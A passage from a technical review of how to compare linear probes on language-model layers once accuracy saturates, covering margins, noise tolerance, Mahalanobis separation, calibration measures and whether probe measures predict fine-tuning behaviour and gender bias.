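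DirectProbe computes its distances without a test set, so the problem with random labels applies to them too. In the example with 500 random points, the two hulls would be at least 5.4 apart. Comparing a measured distance with the distance for shuffled labels would show how much of it comes from having few examples in many dimensions.

### Noise tolerance is a summary of the margins

Another way to compare saturated layers is to add random noise to the activations and see how much makes a trained probe start to fail. Reblitz-Richardson proposed this for comparing training checkpoints. The researcher trains the probe on clean activations, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every coordinate of the test activations. Critical noise is the smallest *σ* at which accuracy drops below a threshold, which Reblitz-Richardson set at 0.6 for two-class tasks.

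For a linear probe, the margins determine the result completely. Adding a noise vector *ε* to *h* changes the raw score by *y*(*w·ε*), which is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*‖*w*‖. If the geometric margin of an example is *m*, its raw score before the noise is *m*‖*w*‖. The length of the weights cancels, and the probability that the probe classifies the noisy example correctly is

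*P*(correct) = Φ(*m*/*σ*).

An example with a margin of 3 stays correct 84% of the time when *σ* is 3 and 62% of the time when *σ* is 10. Expected accuracy at a given noise level is the average of Φ(*m*/*σ*) over the test examples, so we can calculate it without generating any noise.

The clean margins are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 3 in layer A and 4 in layer B. Noise raises their variance to 1 + *σ*², so accuracy is Φ(3/√(1 + *σ*²)) in layer A and Φ(4/√(1 + *σ*²)) in layer B. The table gives the critical noise at three thresholds.

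| Threshold | Layer A | Layer B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.72 |

At a threshold of 0.6, critical noise is almost exactly four times the average margin. Noise at that level is much larger than most margins, so Φ(*m*/*σ*) is close to the straight line 0.5 + 0.4*m*/*σ*, and its average depends only on the average of *m*. A low threshold therefore makes the measure insensitive to the few examples near the boundary. For example, if 99% of a layer's examples lie 5 units on the correct side and 1% lie one unit on the wrong side, accuracy is 99%, below layer A's 99.87%, but critical noise is about 20, well above layer A's 11.8. A threshold closer to the clean accuracy gives the difficult examples more weight, but measuring accuracy precisely at such a threshold again requires many test items, unless the researcher computes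 it from the margins.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that noise tolerance reflects redundancy as well as margin, since a property encoded in many directions should survive noise that would destroy a property encoded in only one. But with a fixed linear probe and equal noise in every direction, redundancy affects tolerance only through the margin. The earlier version of layer B that spreads the difference between the classes over 100 coordinates has a critical noise of 15.8, the same as if a single coordinate held the whole difference, so tolerance to this kind of noise can't be used to distinguish the two.

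Testing only a few noise levels discards much of the information in the margins. Reblitz-Richardson first used levels of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and recorded 10 for any layer that still passed at the highest level. Layers A and B would both score 10 on this set, and both would score 30 on an extended set that added 30 and 100. Neighbouring levels are about a factor of three apart, which is too coarse to show the difference between A and B that the exact calculation shows.

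### Margins that move while accuracy stays at its ceiling

Wilam's probes on OpenCoder-1.5B clearly show margins changing while accuracy is at its ceiling. The probes covered 164 Python elements, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`. Each probe classified whether a word was used in its normal role in the code or appeared elsewhere, for example in a comment or as part of a name. The test prompts used code structures that were not in the training prompts.

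On the untrained network, median accuracy was 0.653 and no probe reached 0.99. At each of the three trained checkpoints that Wilam probed, between 145 and 148 of the 164 probes had an accuracy of at least 0.99, and the median AUROC was 1.000. The median held-out margin was 3.2 on the untrained network and 13.8, 16.5 and 14.8 at the trained checkpoints. Shuffled labels gave margins near zero, which rules out the kind of fitting that inflates training margins.

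Between 4.2 billion and 84 billion training tokens, the margin rose for 128 of the 164 probes. From there to the last checkpoint, at about 2 trillion tokens, it fell for 149. Changes this consistent across probes are very unlikely to come from sampling error.

It is less clear what changed in the network, because Wilam gives the margins "in the probe's own units". A change in these units could come from the separation of the classes, the length of the weights or the scale of the activations. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) shows how much the choice of units can matter in this network. It measures each neuron's response to an element of Python as the difference between the neuron's average activation when the word is in its normal role and when it is not. In raw units, the overall size of the response fell over training for 148 of 169 elements. When Wilam divided each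 neuron's response by that neuron's ordinary spread, the overall size rose for 144 of the 169, because the spread had shrunk.

The `for` loop illustrates the difference. The table shows its response in both units next to the median margin of all 164 probes.

| Training tokens | Median probe margin | `for` loop: raw response | `for` loop: response divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | 13.8 | 184.5 | 239.6 |
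| 84 billion | 16.5 | 143.0 | 270.9 |
| 2 trillion | 14.8 | 96.0 | 251.5 |

Wilam notes that the margin starts to fall at about the point where the raw response does. For this loop, however, the raw response falls from the first trained checkpoint onwards, while the response divided by spread rises and falls as the margin does. This fits a real change in separation better than a change of scale. But this loop is only one of 164 elements, and the neurons in the table are not the activations used as input to the probes. Reporting ‖*w*‖ and the spread of the activations at each checkpoint would help to distinguish the two explanations.

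### Activation scale explains most of the change in critical noise

Reblitz-Richardson's results on OLMo-2 1B at first seemed to show a large change after probe accuracy had levelled off. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. The table gives averages over all 16 layers and lists the critical noise separately for the early and late layers.

| Training step | Accuracy | Critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
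|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Critical noise fell by almost three-quarters, while accuracy barely changed. Late layers tolerated almost 15 times as much noise as early ones at step 10,000, and 7 times as much at the last checkpoint. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the representation became much more fragile during training, and that late layers encoded the property far more robustly than early ones.

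The scale of the activations explains most of both patterns. Their RMS rises from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is more than twice the size of a typical activation in an early layer but less than a third of it in a late layer. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test after rescaling the activations of every layer and checkpoint to an RMS of 1 and retraining the probes. Average critical noise then rose slightly, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The ratio between late and early layers stayed near 2.

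Even that remaining factor of 2 may not reflect better encoding. Rescaling gives the activations in every layer the same RMS, but they can still vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same noise can affect two layers differently. Reblitz-Richardson draws no conclusion from the difference and suggests adjusting the noise to the spread of the activations in each direction.

Comparisons of critical noise between checkpoints need rescaling as much as comparisons between layers do. The paper says the scale problem does not affect comparisons of one layer over training, but its results contradict this. Raw critical noise fell about fourfold over training and rescaled critical noise did not, so the activations must have shrunk relative to the noise. In the early layers alone, raw critical noise fell from 8.6 to 1.4.

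The representation may still have been changing even though the rescaled result is flat. The noise levels are so far apart that one layer moving from 10 to 30 changes the average over 16 layers by 1.25, about as much as the whole rise from 13.8 to 15.0. Gradual changes within several layers could therefore go unnoticed. The result does rule out a general fourfold loss of noise tolerance, which the raw figures suggested.

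Sentence pairs that shared a verb and differed only in context gave a similar result. Raw critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy had levelled off, while the rescaled figure rose from 4.1 to 5.9. On a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, raw critical noise rose from 5.3 at step 353,000 to 6.2 at step 1.4 million. There is no rescaled figure for this model, so growing activations could account for the rise.

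### Three fine-tuned models with similar accuracy

Reblitz-Richardson's best remaining evidence compares three copies of OLMo-2 1B, fine-tuned from the checkpoint at step 1,000. One was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 0.740 for the fables and 0.750 for the other two. Average critical noise was 7.38 for the fables, 6.94 for Darwin and 5.63 for the repeated statements. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that training on the statements made the representation more fragile without changing accuracy.

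An accuracy of 0.75 is not a ceiling, so the experiment does not test whether critical noise helps when accuracy is saturated. The accuracies were also too imprecise to show that the models were equal. If the test set was a fifth of the 240 sentence pairs, accuracies of 0.740 and 0.750 correspond to 71 and 72 correct answers out of 96. Each accuracy then has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, and a larger test set might have revealed a difference.

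The activations differed in scale here too, with those of the model trained on statements about 10% smaller on average and 15 to 20% smaller in deep layers. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recalculated critical noise directly from the probes' margins, which avoids relying on the coarse set of noise levels. The table shows the results, with the gap as a percentage of each of the other two models' values.

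| | Repeated statements | Other two models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 | 29% and 37% |
| Activations rescaled to an RMS of 1 | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 | 22% and 27% |

The order stays the same after rescaling. The rescaled difference between the fables and the statements is 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which only just excludes zero. The interval doesn't account for variation between fine-tuning runs, because each corpus had only one run.

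Reblitz-Richardson reports that rescaling removes about two-thirds of the raw difference of 1.34. But the raw difference is in activation units and the rescaled difference, 0.44, is in units of RMS, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. In percentage terms, rescaling removes only about a quarter of the gap. The scale problem is smaller in this comparison than Reblitz-Richardson suggests, and the wide interval is the more serious weakness.

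The experiments therefore give little support to the claim in the paper's title that fragility still shows differences once accuracy has saturated. Most of the change near the accuracy ceiling came from activation scale, and differences remained after rescaling only where accuracy was far from its ceiling. The derivation above still shows that noise tolerance can separate saturated layers, because margins can. Comparing exact margins on rescaled activations at the 37 original checkpoints would test this on OLMo-2 better than the coarse noise levels do.

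### Separation measured in units of spread

Hai and Li provide stronger evidence that a scaled measure can rank saturated representations. They probed the middle layers of six language models for the gender, race, religion and age of the person a sentence describes. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in a phrase such as "man" or "woman". The probe's AUROC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute.

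Instead of averaging margins, Hai and Li estimated the Mahalanobis separation, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes, along the direction where this ratio is largest:

*s*² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂).

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. The value of *s* is 6 in layer A and 8 in layer B, twice the average scaled margin in each. Doubling the activations or stretching them in only one direction does not change *s*, so it avoids the problem that remains after rescaling to an RMS of 1. In the 24 saturated cases, estimates of *s* ranged from 8.3 to 39.8.

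Hai and Li then made the task harder so that they could check these estimates against accuracy. In the new datasets of 300 sentences, only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute, and the rest were neutral with random labels. AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, and its rank correlation with the earlier estimates of *s* was 0.85. When half the sentences mentioned the attribute, the correlation was 0.76. Representations that looked better separated when accuracy was at its ceiling therefore tended to score higher on the harder task.

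With separations this large, the best possible probe would have an AUROC of about 0.755 in all 24 cases, so overlap between the classes does not explain the correlation. The observed differences must come from how well each probe learned from 300 sentences, most of them uninformative. A larger separation makes the right direction easier to find, which would explain why *s* predicts the ranking. The check is not fully independent, because both datasets came from the same set of sentences and the 24 cases come from only six models.

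The size of *s* also depends on how varied the sentences are. The original sentences followed templates, which keeps the spread within each class small. When a language model paraphrased them, *s* for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8, and *s* for age in GPT-2 Small fell from 18.8 to 7.6. The networks had not changed, and AUROC stayed at 0.984 or higher in every case tested.

Differences in *s* between models may partly reflect the width of their representations. Among the four sizes of GPT-2, *s* rose with model size for every attribute, for example from 10.4 to 18.7 for gender. The larger versions also have wider representations, and adding coordinates can raise the true *s* but never lower it. Estimating Σ in thousands of dimensions from only a few hundred sentences introduces errors that also depend on the width. Layers of the same model usually have the same width, so comparing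 them on the same sentences avoids this problem.

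## Calibration and the quality of a probe's probabilities

The length of a probe's weight vector sets its confidence as well as its raw scores. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it should be right on 90% of the items it labels with a confidence of 0.9. Two layers with the same accuracy can have very different calibration, but much of the difference comes from how the researcher fitted the probe, and adjusting a single parameter can often remove it. Calibration error may therefore not be a reliable way to rank saturated layers.

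### Reliability curves, calibration error and the Brier score

To draw a reliability curve, a researcher sorts the test items into bins by confidence (the probability that the probe gives to its predicted class) and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated probe follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

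ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*n*) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The choice of bins varies. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use 15 bins of equal width. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses ten bins with equal numbers of items, and compares the predicted probability that a statement is true with the share of statements that are true.

A probe can have a low ECE even if its outputs carry no information about the label. With two equally common classes, a probe that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Lehmann and colleagues also found low ECE with less accurate features when they fitted linear probes to 16 frozen image encoders to classify satellite and aerial images. Encoders pretrained on such images had an average accuracy of 0.847 and an ECE of 0.034. A baseline of random, untrained features had an accuracy of 0.739 but almost the same ECE, 0.039.

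The Brier score avoids this problem. For two classes, it is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability of the positive class and *y* is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a probe that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Like log-loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a probe gets the lowest expected score by giving the true probabilities. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses both scores as its main measures and treats ECE as secondary, partly because uninformative predictions can have a low ECE.

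### The two parts of a proper scoring rule

Let *C* be the true share of positives among all items to which the probe gives the same probability *p*. The expected Brier score is then

E[(*p* − *C*)²] + E[*C*(1 − *C*)].

The first term, the calibration error, is zero if every stated probability is correct. The second, the refinement error, is zero if the probe's scores separate the classes completely. Log-loss splits in the same way, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the first term and the entropy of the label in the second. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that earlier authors called the two properties reliability and sharpness.

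Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show how to estimate both the refinement error and the calibration error. They prove that the refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by remapping the classifier's outputs. The loss after recalibration therefore estimates the refinement error, and the reduction in loss estimates the calibration error.

They also calculate the two terms for Gaussian classes like those in layers A and B. The refinement error depends only on the separation between the classes along the probe's direction, in units of their spread. The calibration error also depends on the length of the weight vector, measured in the same units, and is zero when the length equals the separation. The best probe's weight vector therefore has a length of 6 on layer A and 8 on layer B.

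The length of the weights is a property of the fitted probe, since a researcher can set it to any value on any layer. Refinement can reflect the representation, but only through the direction the probe found. In the earlier example with 500 training items in 4,096 dimensions, the average held-out margin on layer A was 2.0, which corresponds to a separation of 4 along the probe's direction, although a separation of 6 is possible on that layer. A reliability curve cannot reveal this loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) points out that calibration curves do not show information lost when a model reduces its input to a score.

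### Two layers with 998 correct answers out of 1,000

Suppose that probes on two layers, E and F, each classify 998 of 1,000 test items correctly. For simplicity, suppose also that each probe has the same confidence on every item, 0.93 on layer E and 0.995 on layer F. Accuracy then exceeds confidence by 0.068 on layer E and by 0.003 on layer F.

Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number, *T*, before converting it to a probability. The researcher chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out data. The table assumes the error rate on those data is also 0.2%.

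| | Layer E | Layer F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| Gap from accuracy | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| Brier score: calibration part | 0.0046 | 0.00001 |
| Brier score: refinement part | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Log-loss (bits) | 0.112 | 0.023 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Mean confidence after scaling | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Log-loss after scaling (bits) | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Scaling raises the typical raw score from 2.6 to 6.2 on layer E and from 5.3 to 6.2 on layer F without changing any prediction. Layer E's log-loss was five times layer F's before scaling, but the two are equal afterwards.

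The same representation could produce both mean confidences. On layer A, a probe with the best direction has a mean confidence of 0.93 if its weight vector has length 1, and 0.995 if it has length 3. Weight decay shortens the vector, so ranking E and F by ECE may only reflect how strongly the researcher regularised each probe.

Standardising the weight decay does not solve this, because the setting that gives the lowest calibration error generally differs from the one that gives the lowest refinement error. Berta and colleagues chose the regularisation for refinement and calibrated afterwards, which lowered the final log-loss by 2% in one theoretical example of logistic regression and by as much as 25% in other settings. When comparing layers, it therefore makes sense to tune each probe on its log-loss after temperature scaling.

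Temperature scaling alone cannot correct a probe whose boundary is off-centre. That also takes an offset, which Platt scaling provides, though an offset can change the probe's predictions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much the offset can matter for confidence that a model states in words. On one benchmark, temperature scaling lowered Gemma3-1B's ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

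Neither method can make a score more informative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Recalibration gave nearly every measure of their confidence a low ECE, so the remaining differences between the measures were in AUROC. When probe accuracy is at its ceiling, AUROC is saturated too, so the remaining option is to compare log-loss after temperature scaling. The scaling removes differences due to regularisation, but the log-loss still depends mainly on a few misclassified items.

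### Too few errors to measure calibration

With 2 errors in 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 0.993 to 0.9998. Layer E's mean confidence of 0.93 is far below this interval, so that probe is clearly underconfident. Layer F's mean confidence of 0.995 is within the interval, and a perfectly calibrated probe with that confidence would make two or fewer errors about one time in eight.

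At an accuracy of 0.998, measuring the gap to within 0.001 (two standard errors) takes about 8,000 test items. Measuring it to within 0.0005, a quarter of the error rate, takes about 32,000 items, and we would expect 64 errors among them. On layer B, collecting 64 errors would take about two million items.

A test set without errors gives only an upper bound on the probe's error rate. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, uses exact binomial limits to calculate how many correct answers in a row would certify that the error rate is below a given level *α*. For a single test at 95% confidence, the number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *α*), so showing that a probe's error rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 items without an error.

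Dividing the items into bins adds a bias. Suppose a probe has a confidence of 0.998 on every item and gets 998 of 1,000 right. With a single bin, its ECE is zero. If there are ten bins of 100 items and the two errors fall in different bins, eight bins have a gap of 0.002 and two have a gap of 0.008, so the ECE is 0.0032. That is more than layer F's gap, although this probe's confidence matches its accuracy exactly.

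Temperature scaling also requires errors, because if the probe classifies every held-out item correctly, no best temperature exists, for the same reason that a probe's weights keep growing on separable training data. With 500 held-out items from layer A, this would happen about half the time. Berta and colleagues also found that their method gave noisier and less clear results on small or easy datasets.

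### Studies of probes on language models

There is little direct evidence about calibration at the ceiling. Recent studies of probe calibration mostly predict whether a language model's answer is correct, where AUROC is usually well below 1. At the ceiling, researchers often need only a decision threshold. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, detected planted errors in arithmetic problems with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants, and set thresholds on the probe's scores to decide when to intervene. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports ECEs from 0.000 to 0.010 for probes that detect machine-generated text, but describes the analysis as small-scale.

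Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of equal AUROC and unequal calibration in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a model's written reasoning were correct. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with probes trained on four datasets.

| Training data | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
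|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| MATH | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked the answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its ECE was three times as high. Both probes used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the difference came from the fitted probes. A researcher who got these two results from different layers might wrongly conclude that one layer represented correctness better.

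Zhang and colleagues also probed earlier points in the reasoning, before the model had written its answer. ECE reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, but the Brier score and accuracy kept improving until the end. Halfway through, accuracy was still 10 points below its peak of 79%. Choosing the position with the lowest ECE would therefore have given a probe that was worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers.

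Calibration also depends on the type of probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained several probes on the same hidden states from five models, with 600 training examples per domain. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error for predicting correctness, and multilayer probes had substantially higher errors in every domain.

Even linear probes can differ greatly in raw calibration. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on answers to 10,000 trivia questions and chose its regularisation on validation data. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE on new questions from the same source was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the confidence the model stated in words. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to 400 medical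 questions. With textbook wording, the probes' average ECE over four models was 0.231.

The tasks differ, but the amount of training data may explain much of this contrast. Mishra and colleagues had 800 training examples, fewer than the number of dimensions, so a linear probe could fit them perfectly and become overconfident. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.086, which they regard as poor because it is above the conventional limit of 0.05. However, they used ten bins and a final test set of only about 100 items, so sampling error alone would give a perfectly calibrated probe an ECE of roughly 0.08 to 0.10.

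Brier scores reflect more than calibration. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that a correctness probe's Brier score improved from 0.157 on Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 on Qwen3-14B, and describes this as better calibration. But if the larger model is right more often, the probe's score can improve without any change in calibration or in the information the probe extracts. A probe that always outputs the model's average accuracy scores 0.16 if that accuracy is 80%, and 0.09 if it is 90%. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which probed models that forecast events, the layers with low Brier scores were mostly those with high AUROC, so the Brier score added little when comparing layers.

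### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A temperature fitted on familiar inputs may not suit new ones. Suppose a probe on layer A is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, where the class means are 6 standard deviations apart, but on a new kind of input they are only 3 apart. Accuracy falls to 93%, while mean confidence falls only to 97%. Two layers that are equally well calibrated on familiar inputs can therefore differ in calibration on new ones if their classes move closer together by different amounts.

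Xi and colleagues' trivia probe on Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.014 on one new set of factual questions and 0.078 on another. Its ranking of answers transferred to mathematics problems, but its probabilities did not. Mishra and colleagues found that the best decision threshold for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 on textbook wording, 0.97 on patients' wording and 0.04 on colloquial wording. AUROC varied much less, at 0.81, 0.73 and 0.70 respectively.

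Lehmann and colleagues tested whether such differences distinguish encoders that look the same on clean data. On two datasets, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a clean ECE of 0.023, and the general-purpose encoders had 0.024. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, these rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. Temperatures fitted on clean images could not prevent this kind of degradation. Across all four datasets, the 16 encoders' ranking by clean ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

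These results come from image encoders, and the clouds also cut average accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34. After a drop that large, accuracy can separate the encoders without calibration. Confidence on unfamiliar inputs is most useful when a probe's accuracy stays high, or when the researcher wants to know how far to trust the probe on unlabelled inputs.

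## Where the measures agree, disagree and predict something else

When probes on two layers have the same accuracy, nobody knows which layer represents the property better, so a measure could rank them wrongly without anyone noticing. One check is whether different measures rank the layers in the same order. A stronger check is whether a measure predicts something outside the probe, such as how the network behaves after further training.

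### Three measures of the same two layers

For parts of speech in ELMo, selectivity and codelength rank layers 1 and 2 in opposite orders. The table shows this with Voita and Titov's results for a single probe. The codelengths are in kilobits and come from the variational code.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real tags | 97.5% | 97.3% | 1, narrowly |
| Accuracy, random tags | 91.9% | 89.4% | |
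| Selectivity (real minus random) | 5.6 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Codelength, real tags | 85 | 103 | 1 |
| Codelength, random tags | 470 | 612 | |
| Codelength gap (random minus real) | 385 | 509 | 2 |

If we subtract codelengths in the way that selectivity subtracts accuracies, the result also favours layer 2. This holds for both codes in all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, and dividing the two codelengths instead of subtracting them gives the same order. Counting bits instead of correct answers therefore doesn't explain why the two measures disagree.

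Without a control task, accuracy and codelength mostly agree. Both generally favour layer 1 for these tags. On each of the seven edge-probing tasks, the layer with the higher accuracy also had the shorter online code. The better layer was layer 2 for named entities and relations, and layer 1 for the other five tasks.

The dispute is therefore about whether to subtract a control. From layer 1 to layer 2, the code for the real tags grows by 18 kilobits and the code for the random tags by 142. The gap between them is larger at layer 2 only because words are harder to memorise from that layer. The codelength for the real tags already measures how easily a probe can extract parts of speech, and the random tags add information about something else. Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to word identity more directly, because it gives every probe the word's identity.

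The ranking of layers by selectivity can also depend on the probe. When Hewitt and Liang predicted dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 than on layer 2. A multilayer probe was more selective on layer 2 (1.4, against −1.0 on layer 1), although it was 3 points more accurate on layer 1.

### Predicting performance after fine-tuning

Comparing measures cannot show which ranking is right, so some researchers have tested probe scores against outcomes that do not involve a probe. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) examines whether ordinary probe accuracy predicts how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

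The study used five pretrained models of 12 layers each, plus 20 more made by training four of those five on scrambled text for 500 to 6,000 steps. Probing every layer for seven properties of sentences, such as verb tense and the depth of the grammatical tree, gave 84 accuracies per model. The study used these accuracies in linear regressions to predict performance on six language-understanding tasks. The baseline was a regression on the same number of random values.

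With the best three accuracies for each task, the prediction error was 42% to 81% lower than the baseline's. However, Zhu and colleagues found those three by searching all 95,284 combinations of three from 84 accuracies for the lowest error, while the baseline had no such search. By a rough calculation, picking the best three of 84 columns of random numbers would also cut the error by about a third, because there are only 25 models to fit. The smallest reduction, 42% on a textual entailment task, is therefore weak evidence. The reductions of 73% to 81% on four tasks are harder to explain by selection.

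They also tried all 12 layers for one property at a time, without selecting among them. The error then fell by 38% to 43% on average, depending on the property. But the baseline was easy to beat, because a regression with 12 random inputs, fitted to 20 models at a time, overfits badly. Predicting the average performance should give about 42% less error than that regression.

Most of the 25 models are also damaged copies of others. Training on scrambled text may lower both probe accuracy and fine-tuned performance, so the regressions may partly reflect how damaged each copy is. Zhu and colleagues used only accuracy, so their study cannot show whether another measure would predict better. Probing is appealing in practice because it took only 0.7 GPU hours and 1.3 CPU hours, compared with about 30 GPU hours for fine-tuning.

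### Predicting which feature a model will rely on

Codelength has stronger support, from an experiment in which accuracy was at its ceiling. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) studied why fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts even though they could learn the correct rule.

In each of their datasets, a target feature determines the label. For example, a sentence is acceptable only if its verb agrees with its subject. A second, spurious feature, such as a first word like "often", usually accompanies the target in the training data. The researchers then add counterexamples, which have the spurious feature but not the target, and record the smallest share at which the model classifies almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). A model that needs few counterexamples readily adopts the target feature.

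Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features and varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50%. BERT and T5, another pretrained language model, learned every target feature with more than 99% accuracy when tested on it alone, so this accuracy could not predict which pairs would need many counterexamples.

The ratio of the spurious feature's codelength to the target's did predict the required share of counterexamples. A higher ratio means that the target is relatively easier to extract. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. With only 20 pairs, these figures are imprecise. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.59 to −0.93 for BERT and almost reaches zero for GPT-2.

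For BERT and RoBERTa, much of the predictive power came from the spurious feature's codelength alone, which correlated with the outcome at −0.71 and −0.73. For T5 the same correlation was only −0.27, so the comparison with the target mattered more.

The effect is clearer in an artificial experiment in which a small recurrent network read sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target feature was whether it contained a 1, the two features had similar codelengths, and the network ignored the spurious one once 0.1% of the examples it saw were counterexamples. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target's codelength was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

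That long code was 398 kilobits for 200,000 labels, about twice the length of the uniform code. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting on the small early blocks, so the length partly reflects how they trained the network. The area under the validation loss curve, which is closely related to the online codelength, gave correlations of −0.64 for BERT and −0.81 for T5.

They trained all of the network's weights when computing the codelengths, which is the main limitation for probing. The codelengths therefore describe how quickly the whole network learns a feature, and the outcome they predict also comes from training the whole network. A probe on frozen activations might predict that outcome less well. They also did not test whether making a feature easier to extract causes the model to use it more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards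 More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning and reports the same bias.

Two networks with equally low scores can also respond differently to training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of an OLMo model that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. These are task scores rather than probe accuracies, but they show the same limitation of measuring performance at a single point.

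### Predicting gender bias

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) asked whether the compression of gender, measured with the online code, tracks biased behaviour, whereas Lovering and colleagues predicted what a model would learn. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from their biographies and, separately, to resolve coreference. For each task they used the original training data and three altered versions meant to reduce bias.

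On coreference, compression explained 82% of the variance in how much better the models did on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradicted them. On occupation prediction, it explained at most 35% of the variance in any of nine bias measures, and usually much less.

The occupation results are still informative because the researchers also tested how well the changes lasted. They froze each fine-tuned network and trained a new final classifier on the original, biased data. In the table, bias is the correlation between an occupation's share of women and how much more often the model recognises the occupation for women who hold it than for men who do.

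| Training data for the network | Compression of gender | Bias at first | Bias with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| More examples of the rarer gender | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fewer examples of the commoner gender | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Using fewer examples of the more common gender more than halved the bias but left compression almost unchanged, and most of the bias returned when the classifier was retrained. Compression had correctly indicated that gender was still easy to extract. Across all the models, compression explained 5% of the variance in this bias measure before retraining and 30% after.

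The strong coreference result rests on less evidence than it seems to. Two of the four training sets gave compressions of about 2.0 and score gaps of about 7 points, while the other two gave compressions of 1.5 and gaps of a little over 2 points. Repeating each condition with ten random seeds adds data points to these two groups but no new conditions. Orgad and colleagues compared compression with CEAT, a test based on distances between word vectors, which explained 25% of the variance in the same gap. They did not compare it with probe accuracy, which might have predicted the gap as well as compression did.

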